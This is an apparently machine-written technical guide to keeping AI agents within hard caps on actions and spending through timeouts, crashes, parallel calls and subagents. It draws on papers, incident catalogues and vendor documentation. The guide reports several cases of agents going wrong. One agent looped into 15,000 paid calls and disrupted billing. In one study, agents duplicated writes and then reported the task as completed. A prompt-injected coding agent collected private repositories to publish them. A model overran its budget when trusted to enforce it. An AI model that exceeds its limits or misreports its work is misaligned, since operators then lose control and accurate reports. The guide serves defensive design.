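# Keeping agent safety limits consistent across retries, crashes and parallel tool calls

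## What an action limit is, and why counting actions is hard

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it search files, send messages, run commands or make payments. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, the software around the model (the harness) runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. A cap is a hard limit on how much an agent may do in one session, which covers all the work on a task, including retries, restarts and any subagents. Developers set caps to limit how much an agent can do if it misreads a situation or an attacker misleads it. Caps can be high; *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that make agents use excessive resources, allows 100 model calls and 400 tool calls per task run.

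For example, an online shop might use an incident-response agent to fix a failing checkout. The agent may read logs and dashboards freely, but the operator allows it only 20 production writes per session. A production write is any action that changes the live system, such as adding a server or rolling back a release. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) mentions an incident agent with this same limit. Three workers, A, B and C, share the job and the 20 writes, and each is a separate process running its own loop. A stored count starts at zero and should go up by one with every write.

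### Totals, rates and concurrency

The shop's limit is cumulative, meaning it applies to the total and doesn't refill before the session ends. Many familiar limits do refill. A rate limit restricts use per unit of time. In Google Cloud's example, a customer who uses up a quota of 1,000 requests a day must wait until the next day for 1,000 more. A concurrency limit restricts how many operations run at once, so a slot opens whenever one finishes.

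Neither a rate limit nor a concurrency limit would be enough for the shop. A rate limit of 20 writes an hour lets an agent make 200 over a ten-hour night, and a concurrency limit of three doesn't limit the total. Miscounting also matters less with a rate limit, because the error disappears at the next reset, whereas an error in a cumulative count lasts for the rest of the session.

Google Cloud also has allocation quotas, which limit how much a customer can hold at once, such as 100 virtual machines. Deleting a machine frees up quota. An agent can't free up a limit on production writes this way, because reversing a bad configuration change takes another write.

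A limit on model turns can allow more actions than turns if the model can call several tools per turn. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of tool use, stops the model after 16 steps and permits at most one tool call per step, so it also limits the model to 16 calls. Many agents can make more than one call per step. Claude, for example, may by default call several tools in a single response, according to *Parallel tool use*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. At five calls per response, 16 steps allow 80 actions. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an agent's bill, therefore sets separate limits on turns and calls. Its strictest setting allows three tool-using turns in a row, two calls per turn and ten calls in total.

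### Checking before and noticing afterwards

A limit can block an action before it starts, or detect afterwards that the agent has gone too far. The cost breaker in *Persistent Billable State* does the latter. It ends the run once accumulated cost passes a threshold, which prevents later calls but not the spending in the turn that passed it. Such overspending is hard to avoid entirely, because the price of a call may not be known until the call ends. Zhu and Wang point to an earlier system, Agent Contracts, whose monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before its usage is known. The shop's limit is easier to enforce because a production write always counts as exactly one, so the harness can check in advance whether it fits.

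Even a check made in advance only helps if every limited action has to pass through it. The component that makes the check is called the enforcement point, and it can be put in the wrong place. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of cases in which agents overran their budgets, describes an agent framework with a built-in cap on iterations. The model sometimes produced malformed tool calls, which the model provider rejected, and the framework's internal retry loop ran out of retries before the cap could trigger. None of the ten runs finished, and the cap did not stop any of them.

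### Three ways to lose count

Counting to 20 would take a few lines of code if the agent were one program on one machine, doing one thing at a time. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1997) argues that the hard problems of distributed computing include concurrency and partial failure, where one part of a system stops and the rest carries on, but not moving data across the wire. The shop's agent faces both of these problems as soon as it starts work.

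Suppose the agent has made 12 writes and the stored count is 12. Then a write times out:

1. Worker A sends a request to add one server to the checkout pool.
2. The server joins the pool, which makes 13 real writes. The network drops the reply.
3. After two minutes the harness gives up waiting, treats the call as a failure, leaves the count at 12 and sends the request again.
4. A second server joins the pool, and this time the reply arrives. The count goes to 13. The agent has made 14 writes.

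If the session runs on until the count reaches 20, the agent will have made 21 writes. Counting every attempt would prevent this, but if the network had dropped the *request* instead of the reply, two attempts would have produced one write, and the agent would have lost a write it was entitled to. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, avoids the problem by switching off automatic retries in its client library, so a failed request stays failed. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a shop that can't take payments without its server probably needs failed requests to be retried.

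A crash does similar damage. Start this time from 15 writes and a count of 15:

1. Worker B rolls the checkout back by one release. That is write number 16.
2. B's process dies before it can record the write.
3. A replacement process reads the log, finds 15 writes and no rollback, and rolls back by one release.

The count is now 16, but the agent has made 17 writes, and the shop is running a version one release older than intended. Restarting from a log is normal practice. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the record of events outside the harness, so that when a harness crashes, a new one can fetch the record and resume from the last event. Such a log can restore only what the old process recorded. Cloudflare's documentation for running agents describes a more cautious default, in which losing the container fails the interrupted turn and rerunning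 that turn is optional. A developer who turns on the rerun still has to ask whether the turn had already changed something.

Recording the write before making it can also make the count wrong, because a crash between the two steps leaves a count of 16 for 15 real writes. Both orders can fail because the count and the checkout system are on different machines, and no single step changes both. Messages and retries over an unreliable network cannot guarantee that two machines do the same thing at the same time, even if every message happens to get through (Dahlin, lecture notes on computer systems). Discovering the discrepancy later does not help either. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, notes that an accounting failure after an external effect "cannot undo that effect".

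For the last way of losing count, nothing has to break. The agent has made 19 writes, and the count is 19:

1. Worker A reads the count and sees one write left.
2. Worker B reads the count and sees one write left.
3. Both go ahead, for a total of 21 writes.
4. Each stores what it believes to be the new count, 20.

This race is hard to spot because the record looks correct afterwards. In Zhu and Wang's version, two cut-off branches each read one unit remaining and use it, and the copies of the count later agree on a plausible value of zero. If worker C had read the count at the same moment, the total would have been 22. A single worker can cause the same race if its model requests two writes in one response and the harness runs them together. Anthropic suggests that tools with side effects or shared state might be better run one after another. That removes the race inside each worker but leaves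 the one between workers. *Agent libOS* therefore separates a preflight check, which can reject an oversized request but reserves nothing for it, from a reservation, which sets aside part of the cap before the action starts.

### Why a caller cannot tell what happened

The timeout would be harmless if worker A could find out which message had gone missing. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article for the payments company Stripe, goes through the possibilities. The connection may fail at the start, the call may break off while the server is working, or the call may succeed and the connection break before the server can report it. Sometimes the error settles the question. If no connection was ever made, a retry is safe. Often all that the caller has is silence, and silence fits several histories. The worker wants exactly one new server:

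| What happened to the request | What worker A sees | Servers added if A retries successfully | Servers added if A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Timeout | 1 | 0 |
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 2 | 1 |
| It is still on its way and will take effect later | Timeout | 2 | 1 |

Retrying is right only in the top row, but A can't tell from the middle column which row applies, so the request has an uncertain outcome. Lampson (1993) described the sender's position as a choice between possible duplicates and possible loss, and thought loss was usually less bad. AWS's engineering guidance, *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, describes performing an action at most once or at least once as relatively simple, but the shop needs both guarantees together.

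A can handle a lost reply by listing the servers in the pool and retrying only if the new one is missing. This check fails for a late commit, the bottom row of the table, where the request takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting. A sees that the new server is missing and retries, and then the original request takes effect too.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, tested current models on simulated services that could time out without revealing whether a write had gone through. Told to act exactly once, frontier models duplicated only 0.5% of writes whose acknowledgement was lost, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in flight, they duplicated in 56% of episodes. Better judgement would not have prevented this, because the models had no evidence of what had happened to the request. When Li compared pairs of episodes that differed only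 in whether the timed-out write had gone through, the agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical episode.

So the agent's own account is also a poor basis for counting actions. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request, solves much of the problem where the service supports it.

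### Two demands on the limit

The shop's operator wants the agent never to make more than 20 production writes, and wants any write that the cap permits to go through. The first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, explain a safety property as one where nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property as one where something good eventually happens. Their standard example of liveness is availability, which means that every request eventually gets a response. A refusal is also a response, so an action limit needs a somewhat stricter definition of availability, which is that permitted work can proceed.

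An action limit is hard to build because it must be both safe and available, even when messages are lost and processes crash. Meeting only one of these demands is trivial, since a limit that refuses every action is safe and one that allows every action is available.

The race over the last write is a problem of linearizability, which Herlihy and Wing define in *Linearizability*. Each operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between its call and its response. Even when calls overlap, the outcome must match some order in which they ran one at a time, and an operation that finished before another began must come first in that order. One of the paper's examples of a violation is a queue in which a process inserts an item once and two processes each remove it. Granting the twentieth write to both A and B is the same mistake, because a single remaining write is granted twice.

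A linearizable counter can still allow the race if reading it and updating it are separate operations. "A reads 19, B reads 19, A stores 20, B stores 20" is a legal order of events for a stored number. The shop needs one indivisible operation that checks whether the count is below 20 and, if so, adds one. Then whichever of A and B comes first gets the write, and the other gets a refusal. Keeping such a counter running when machines fail also requires mechanisms such as consensus (agreement among several machines on one order of events) and leases (exclusive rights that expire). And a linearizable counter orders only its own operations, so it can't ensure that the checkout system added one server rather than two.

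The two demands conflict during a network partition, a failure that leaves groups of machines unable to reach each other. Suppose the shop keeps a copy of the count near each worker, and every copy reads 19 when a partition separates C from A and B. C then has a write to make. Its copy reads 19 whether or not A has just used the last allowed write, and no message can get through to tell C which is true. Going ahead could take the agent over its limit, but waiting could hold up a write that the operator allowed, possibly the one that would have fixed the checkout.

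Gilbert and Lynch use the same reasoning to sketch a proof of the CAP theorem (consistency, availability and partition tolerance). In a network where communication can fail, no service can both keep a single shared value that behaves as if it were stored on one machine and answer every request. A long enough delay has the same effect as a lost message.

So somebody has to decide in advance whether a worker that cannot check the limit should refuse (fail closed) or carry on (fail open). Zhu and Wang put safety first. Their protocol is meant to enforce the limit through crashes and partitions, and they accept that a permanently cut-off branch that has used up its share of the budget "can safely refuse forever".

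## Find out what existing tools enforce and how agents have exceeded their limits

The shop's operator may not need to build a cap from scratch, because agent frameworks, model providers and gateways (services that pass an agent's requests on to a provider) all offer limits of some kind. But a limit can count the wrong thing or check too late, so it helps to know how such limits have failed elsewhere before relying on one. The counting problems are much the same for spending and production writes, but most of the public evidence concerns spending, probably because overspending leaves a bill and an extra rollback may not.

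### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets* collects complaints from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, from 2023 to April 2026. To qualify, a project needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either a budget setting or an issue whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan searched the trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate issues. Each one reports a loss in money or tokens, describes a specific mechanism, or shows a maintainer acknowledging the problem.

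Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. In another 28, a maintainer admitted that a budget feature was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 are requests for such a feature and 5 are borderline. In the most expensive incident, a user ran up an unintended bill of about $2,150. In another, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days while the agent was stuck in a loop, compacting its own context.

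A second rater labelled the issues again without seeing the first set of labels. Khan measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of entries on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raters chose among four labels: a bug since fixed, a bug not yet fixed, a maintainer's comment and a feature request. They agreed on 89% of entries, where chance would give about 35%, so kappa was 0.84, which is high. This agreement doesn't quite validate the figure of 63, because the two bug labels cover 82 rows and Khan reached 63 through a separate sorting that can't be reproduced from the published labels alone.

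Khan also grouped all 110 rows by mechanism:

| Main mechanism | Rows | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the operator could not see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 | 7 |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation fan-out (several subagents spending at once) | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings that the framework silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
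| Images and other media that multiplied costs | 6 | 2 |

The raters agreed much less about these groups (kappa 0.44). If both used the eight groups about equally often, they put only about half of the rows in the same group. They agreed more on invisible costs (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65), so the counts for retry loops, delegation and missing budget features are among the less reliable ones.

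The counts also don't support Khan's conclusion that the most frequently recorded failure is a well-meant check that breaks under concurrency. This failure is the delegation case, which accounts for 11 rows, compared with 12 for a missing budget feature and 27 for retry loops.

The catalogue doesn't show how often agents overspend, because Khan picked projects partly for signs of budget trouble, searched them for more, and had no count of the sessions that stayed within budget. As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems and read 186 of their 3,461 issues. Twelve of the 20 projects had cases that seemed to qualify. One person classified all the issues, often from a title and first comment, but the result still suggests that the same failures recur in independently developed projects, which is all Khan claims.

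The catalogue has 25 cases from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but the number of agent projects grew over the same period, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the problem got worse. Khan also describes gathering nearly all the rows in summer and autumn 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 cases dated 2026.

Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. A collection of user complaints is unlikely to include such a case, but the shop still can't count on someone else finding a bug first.

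### Missing caps and miscounted caps

An overrun can happen because nobody set a cap or because a cap failed. Nobody seems to have set one for an accounting agent at an unnamed financial-services company, a case described in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) covers the report for the security press, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells the case in detail.

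The agent was reconciling anomalies in a ledger. It encountered a corrupted null value, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions because it had write access to the billing databases.

That works out to roughly $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. A cap of 500 calls would have ended the run after about two minutes, at a cost of about $1,700. Churchill interprets the case as one of a missing cap, which fits the facts, since they include no limit of any kind.

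A billing alert would have come too late. According to InfoQ (2026), the activity log on Amazon's cloud, AWS, records a call within minutes, but the call's cost reaches the billing data a day later. AWS can also cut off access automatically when spending passes a budget, but it evaluates these budget actions only when the budget data refreshes. One practitioner pointed out that someone with a stolen key could run up $14,000 in charges for Claude models before the cut-off took effect. This casts some doubt on whether operators who need a session-level cap on Bedrock, AWS's model service, should use budget actions, as *Token Budgets* recommends.

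For several days in late June 2026, the refillable allowance that limits how much people can use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, drained much too fast. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology and business outlet, reports that some users used up their whole allowance with a single message and others lost it while doing nothing. OpenAI found several faults acting together, including automatic code reviews that ran too often, repeated background retries and errors in counting usage. It reset the allowances twice within 48 hours.

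The excess reviews and retries used tokens, so even an accurate count would have exhausted the allowance. The usage record also had errors. According to Huxiu, it included requests that never finished or that OpenAI had throttled, and it recorded background reviews under the wrong model. Both problems left users without allowance for work they had paid to do. A limit that overcounts is still safe, but it blocks permitted work.

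Spending can also exceed its limit. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reports a bill of $812.47 for July 2026, despite a configured organisation limit of $600.

Microsoft found a clearer case of a miscounted cap in TokenOps, a system it built to limit what a single agent run may cost. Microsoft tested it with a research agent that handed its findings to a summarising agent. The two agents shared a run with one budget, for example $2, but they were separate processes, and each kept its own count in memory, starting from zero. Together they could spend $4 while every local check passed. The software had passed all its tests despite this bug. Microsoft fixed it by moving the count into a ledger that both agents read and write.

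### Limits on steps and limits on money

Most agent frameworks limit how many steps an agent takes. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, all widely used, do this with settings called `recursion_limit`, `max_iter` and `max_turns`. Khan tested whether these settings also limit spending, because the catalogue shows operators using them for that purpose. The test reproduced a retry loop from one of the catalogued incidents, with a budget of two cents and 30 runs per framework. All three frameworks exceeded the budget in every run, with limits of 20 steps for LangGraph, 5 iterations for CrewAI and 4 turns for AutoGen. In a second test, with a budget of about half a cent and models from three other providers or price tiers, spending reached as much as 1,395% of the budget.

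The settings worked as intended, but they count steps, and Khan judged them by dollars spent. The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Khan had turned off the model's randomness and each framework's runs were nearly identical. Still, the result is a good reason not to use a step limit as a spending limit, since one step can cost many times more than another.

Step limits can also end a run badly. The OpenAI Agents SDK also has a `max_turns` setting. *Token Budgets* records that when a user asked about ending a run more gracefully, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now". At the shop, an agent could stop halfway through a configuration change.

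Khan tested two tools that track spending. One was a small callback inside the agent's process, modelled on AgentGuard, and the other was the LiteLLM gateway. Both exceeded the two-cent budget in all 30 runs because they checked spending only after each call returned.

If an agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot (how far real use exceeds the cap) is at most the cost of one call. Parallel calls can make it larger. Suppose an agent has spent $4.99 of $5 and starts ten 40-cent calls at once. All ten pass the check, and the total comes to $8.99. LiteLLM may have improved on this since Khan's test, as Microsoft cites LiteLLM documentation on budgets for agent sessions and on reserving spending.

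Khan's own library never exceeded the budget, because it reserves each call's maximum possible cost before making the call. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did equally well, so checking the budget before each call seems to matter more than the choice of tool.

Another weakness of gateways is that they usually attach a budget to a key, a user or a team rather than to a single run. Microsoft makes this point about LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare's AI Gateway, in a comparison that favours its own product. A gateway handles requests separately and doesn't track which ones belong to the same run. LiteLLM's team budget can cover a whole run if every call uses the same team key, but other work on that key would use up the same budget. An operator could avoid this by issuing a new key for each session.

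TokenOps instead gives every run an identifier and attaches it to each call, including calls by subagents. Before a call, it compares the call's worst-case cost with what remains of the run's budget, and it can shorten the call's output or refuse the call. Afterwards, it records the true cost in the shared ledger. By default, each process reads a local copy of the count and updates the ledger just after the call, for speed. A stricter mode reads the shared ledger before every call.

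Even the stricter mode may allow the race over the last write that the shop's workers had. Microsoft describes the check as a counter read and a comparison, so two agents that both see 40 cents left of a $2 budget could each make a 30-cent call, and the run would end at $2.20. The ledger records calls in progress, and subtracting their worst-case costs from the remaining budget would prevent this, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the check does that. Its example wouldn't reveal the problem because the research agent had finished before the summariser started.

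Microsoft reports that, compared with using no controls, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 over 27 trials and raised the number of runs that succeeded within the budget from 18 to 26. Some of the saving presumably comes from switching to cheaper models. It's unclear whether the one remaining run exceeded the budget or failed to finish, so these results don't show whether the cap always held.

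### Limits on actions

None of these tools would count the shop's production writes as a separate category. Two others come closer. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends a cap on tool calls per session and budgets per reasoning cycle, task and day. The product AgentCore Policy applies these rules at a gateway before each call. The gateway sits outside the agent's loop, so an attacker who manipulates the agent's prompt can't bypass the limit.

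A maximum of 20 write-tool calls would be nearly the right rule for the shop. But AWS does not say in this guidance whether a repeated call counts twice, and that would depend on where the retry happens. If worker A's harness resends its request through the gateway, the gateway receives two calls, even if only one server joins the pool. If a client library behind the gateway repeats the request, the gateway receives one call, but two servers may join.

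GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside GitHub's automation service, limits the writes an agent can make. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the agent has read-only permissions, and every write goes through a system called safe outputs. Limits can be enforced there because the agent has no permission to write any other way. Certain high-risk writes, including assigning work to another agent and starting another workflow, have a default maximum of one, which the operator can change.

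GitHub chose the low default to prevent exponential growth. If a workflow could start three agents, and each of those could start three more, the fourth round alone would add 81 agents. With a maximum of one, each round adds one agent. GitHub's example implies that every new agent gets its own allowance, so other controls have to end the chain. The agent step times out after 20 minutes by default, and the operator can set a deadline after which the workflow no longer runs.

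GitHub also lets operators restrict how often one person can start a workflow, for example to five runs an hour. By default, this doesn't apply to people with write access to the repository, who are probably the most likely to rerun a failed workflow. The page doesn't cover how a rerun affects the write count. If each rerun starts with a fresh allowance of writes, the total for a task can exceed the limit on a single run.

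### What the documentation leaves open

The table below compares the tools on the points that matter for a session cap. "Unstated" means the supplier's description of the limit leaves the point open. The entries for the frameworks and LiteLLM come from Khan's tests and Microsoft's comparison. "Not checked" marks points that neither source settles.

| Tool | What it counts | When it checks | Where it keeps the count | After a resume | Parallel calls | Subagents |
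|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | Steps, iterations or turns | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| LiteLLM | Money, by project, team or user | After the call, in Khan's test | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | One budget if they share a team key |
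| TokenOps | Money, by run; also steps | Before the call, at worst-case cost | Shared ledger; by default, checks read a local copy | A halted run stays halted until an operator resumes it; crashes unstated | Can limit calls in progress; unstated whether the budget check subtracts them | Share the run's budget |
| AWS AgentCore Policy | Tool calls by session; budgets by cycle, task and day | Before the call | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
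| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Writes, by type | Before the write | Unstated | Unstated | One agent job at a time per AI engine | One assignment by default; later agents seem to get their own allowance |

The column on resuming has the most serious gaps, and sessions can restart far more often than an operator might expect. In a post called *GPT-5.6*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reports that one session in the logs initialised 76 times in 29.3 hours, about once every 23 minutes. This is one person's reading of a faulty client, but it shows that a cap may have to hold across many restarts. If the shop's harness kept its count in memory and started 76 times, each start would reset the allowance of 20, and the agent could make 1,520 writes without any check failing.

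A halted run is easier to handle than a crashed one because there is a record that it stopped. TokenOps keeps the halt in its ledger, so it refuses later calls on the same run. Microsoft doesn't describe what happens to a call that is in progress when its process crashes. The ledger could keep counting the call's worst-case cost against the budget, or it could drop the call and free up money the agent may already have spent.

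Settings for subagents can mislead too. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, another forum user shares a Codex configuration that includes `max_concurrent_threads_per_session = 2`. Despite the "per session" in its name, this setting limits only how many threads run at once, so an agent could start hundreds of subagents over a long session, two at a time.

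## Decide what the limit counts, over which session, and which way it may err

Before the shop's operator chooses or builds a counter, somebody has to define "20 production writes per session", including what counts as one write, when a session ends, and how to count a write that may or may not have happened. Otherwise, two engineers could each build a working counter and get different totals for the same night's work.

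### What counts as one write

An operator can count attempts (requests the harness sends), accepted requests (those that reach the service and that it doesn't reject), effects (changes that actually happen) or money. While nothing fails, attempts, accepted requests and effects come to the same number. They diverge after a timeout. Suppose worker A asks for one new server, gets no reply and asks once more, and each server costs $5 a day:

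| What happened | Attempts | Accepted requests | Effects | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both requests got lost | 2 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| The first got lost and the retry worked | 2 | 1 | 1 | $5 |
| Both worked, but the first reply got lost | 2 | 2 | 2 | $10 |
| The first worked, and the service recognised the retry as a repeat | 2 | 2 | 1 | $5 |

The operator cares about effects, because extra servers and rollbacks can harm the shop. After a timeout, the harness can't observe effects or accepted requests, but it can always count its own attempts. So it makes sense to state the limit in effects and enforce it by counting attempts.

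The number of attempts is never lower than the number of effects if two conditions hold. First, every resend must pass through the enforcement point, so a client library must not silently retry behind it. Second, each counted attempt may make at most one change, so a call that adds five servers must count as five writes, or the operator must forbid it.

Existing systems count different things. *AGIBenchmark* counts actual requests and tool executions instead of the iterations its software kit reports, and a proxy refuses any request that would exceed the limit. *Agent libOS* counts logical model calls, so a call and its automatic retries count as one, and the total may differ from the number of physical requests or the provider's bill. A logical count of the shop's writes would be 1 in every row of the table. That is a fair measure of what the agent asked for, but it misses the second server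 in the third row.

An operator can also limit retries separately. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on each coding agent's iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. One example budget allows 100 tool calls and 5 retries. Retries draw on the same parent budget as the original work, so an agent can't get extra calls by failing.

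### What counts as one session

If every new process starts a new session, a cap of 20 writes per session resets after each crash. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, part of the documentation for its Claude Agent SDK, describes a similar limitation in the `maxBudgetUsd` setting, which counts only what the current call to the SDK spends. If a later call resumes the session, the earlier spending appears in the reported total but doesn't count towards the budget. A session with a $5 budget could run once, resume three times and spend about $20. A `/clear` command, which wipes the conversation, also starts the budget over.

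The reported total is not a safe substitute. The software saves it when the process exits normally, and after a crash the final result may show zero. An operator who wants to cap the whole session has to keep the total elsewhere.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a design, which they have not yet built, in which agents borrow permissions for short periods and each loan uses up part of a budget that refills. The component that issues an agent's credentials creates the session when the owner starts a task, so the agent can't reset its budget by asking for a new session. The budget is tied to the chain of credentials that began with the owner, and subagents share it with their parent.

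The shop can use the same idea for a cap that doesn't refill. When the operator starts the job, the enforcement point creates an identifier and stores the count under it. Worker B's replacement process presents the same identifier, finds 15 writes on record and has five left. A resumed run does the same.

Compacting the context (replacing a long conversation with a summary) changes what the model sees but not what the agent has done, so the count shouldn't be stored in the conversation. The model also can't be left to enforce its own limit. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks even when told what its tool calls cost. The methods that enforced the budget from outside the model never exceeded it.

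*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the simpler methods of enforcing a budget were so cautious that they limited how many tasks the models could complete well within budget.

Subagents should count toward the same session limit. *Agent libOS* charges each process's use to that process and all its ancestors. It also prevents copies of saved state from reusing spent budget. Suppose the shop saves a checkpoint after 12 writes, and the original run then uses its last eight. A copy started from the checkpoint would seem to have eight writes left, but *Agent libOS* makes it reserve its budget from the current parent, which has none remaining.

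Parkinson and colleagues end a session when the agent's context is discarded, which suits their aim of tracking which private information an agent has read. That rule doesn't work for an action cap, because the extra servers still exist after the context is gone. The shop's session should end when the operator closes the task.

Only the operator should be able to increase the agent's budget. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, a request that would exceed the budget goes to the owner. If the owner approves, the issuer logs a temporary top-up that the agent can use only for the approved actions in the same session and task.

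A software bug can also add to an agent's budget. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for agent sessions, lets one agent hand part of its budget to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 5 calls left could hand over −10 and end up with 15. The next version fixed this.

Another route is a repair step that restores spent budgets. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study harnesses in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which then gets its attempts back. If each step has its own limit on repairs, two steps can go on repairing each other forever while both counters show credit. A single limit on repairs across the whole run prevents this. With R repairs allowed in total, the worst case is:

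total attempts = (R + 1) × (sum of the steps' attempt limits)

The same arithmetic applies to top-ups. If an on-call engineer may restore all 20 writes twice, the real cap is 60, and the specification should give that number.

### Charge the doubtful cases

A timeout can leave it unclear whether a write happened, so some counts will be wrong. Overcounting wastes part of the allowance, while undercounting lets the agent exceed the cap. For a safety limit, overcounting is usually the better error, so the counter should include uncertain writes.

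Call the cap C, the settled use S and the outstanding reservations R. The rule that must hold at every moment, the cap's invariant, is:

S + R ≤ C

Before each write, the enforcement point checks that S + R + 1 is no more than 20 and reserves one write. After that, the count changes as follows:

| Event | Settled use (S) | Reservations (R) |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcement point admits a write | No change | +1 |
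| The service confirms the write | +1 | −1 |
| Evidence shows that the write never happened and never will | No change | −1 |
| The outcome is uncertain | No change | No change |

Admitting a write is the only step that raises S + R, and the enforcement point checks each write before admitting it. The check and the reservation have to be one atomic operation so that two parallel calls can't both claim the last write the limit allows.

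Suppose 17 writes have succeeded and three have timed out. S is 17 and R is 3, so the agent must stop, although it may have made only 17 writes. If the counter dropped the three timed-out writes, the agent could make three more and reach 23. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only when it can certify that the action never started, and charges the maximum for an ambiguous outcome unless it has a better measurement. In the *Token Budgets* library, any failed call simply forfeits its whole reservation.

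Stopping early can also leave a change half finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside part of the declared budget so that a stopped agent can still write a handoff. The shop could similarly reserve two of its 20 writes for finishing or undoing a change, leaving 18 for ordinary work. Adding two writes to the 20 instead would raise the cap to 22.

### Separate caps for separate harms

In a plain count, adding a server and deleting the customer database each count as one write. Weighting the actions is an obvious fix. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for read access, 3 for write access and 9 for administrative access, but they caution that these weights don't estimate the loss an action could cause. A weighted limit also lets an agent take fewer small actions and use the remaining allowance for a large one.

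A simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues shows why some actions need more than a budget. A malicious instruction tells a coding agent to collect its owner's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth. A separate, absolute rule against combining untrusted input, private data and an outside channel stops it from publishing them. The parameters are illustrative, but any budget large enough for one harmful action permits at least one. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend banning actions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use.

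The shop might allow 20 production writes, including at most two rollbacks, and $5 of model calls. It might also require approval for every deletion of customer data. An action goes ahead only if every cap that applies to it has room, and the invariant holds for each cap separately. *Concordat* works roughly this way, tracking tokens, tool calls and dollars and stopping a run when any limited amount reaches zero. Its software doesn't include model prices, so the application has to report the dollars spent. The early version that accepted negative amounts also failed to enforce an exhausted dollar budget, so each extra cap needs its own test.

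### When the cost is unknown until the call ends

Unlike a production write, a model call doesn't use a fixed amount of resources. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each agent a contract that specifies its inputs and outputs, permitted tools, resource and time limits, success criteria and stopping conditions. A monitor outside the agent adds up the agent's use after each action and stops the agent once it exceeds a limit, so a single call can still overshoot.

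Ye and Tan tested this on 50 research topics, with one agent to gather material, one to analyse it and one to write the report. In one run, the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000, a 40% overshoot. They present this as evidence that enforcement works, and report zero "conservation violations" across all 50 runs. The two claims are compatible because their test for conservation violations checks whether the budgets handed out add up to more than the total, not whether an agent exceeds its own budget.

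Their best-known result is even weaker evidence about the cap. On 70 coding problems, agents with a contract used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 used by agents without one. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But 3,461 tokens is 7% of the 50,000 that the contract allowed, so the token limit can rarely have stopped an agent. The contracts also cut the maximum number of iterations from six to three and showed agents their remaining budget. These changes seem more likely to have caused the reduction.

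To keep a single call from exceeding the cap, the enforcement point has to reserve the most that the call could cost:

reservation = input price × highest estimate of input tokens + output price × output limit

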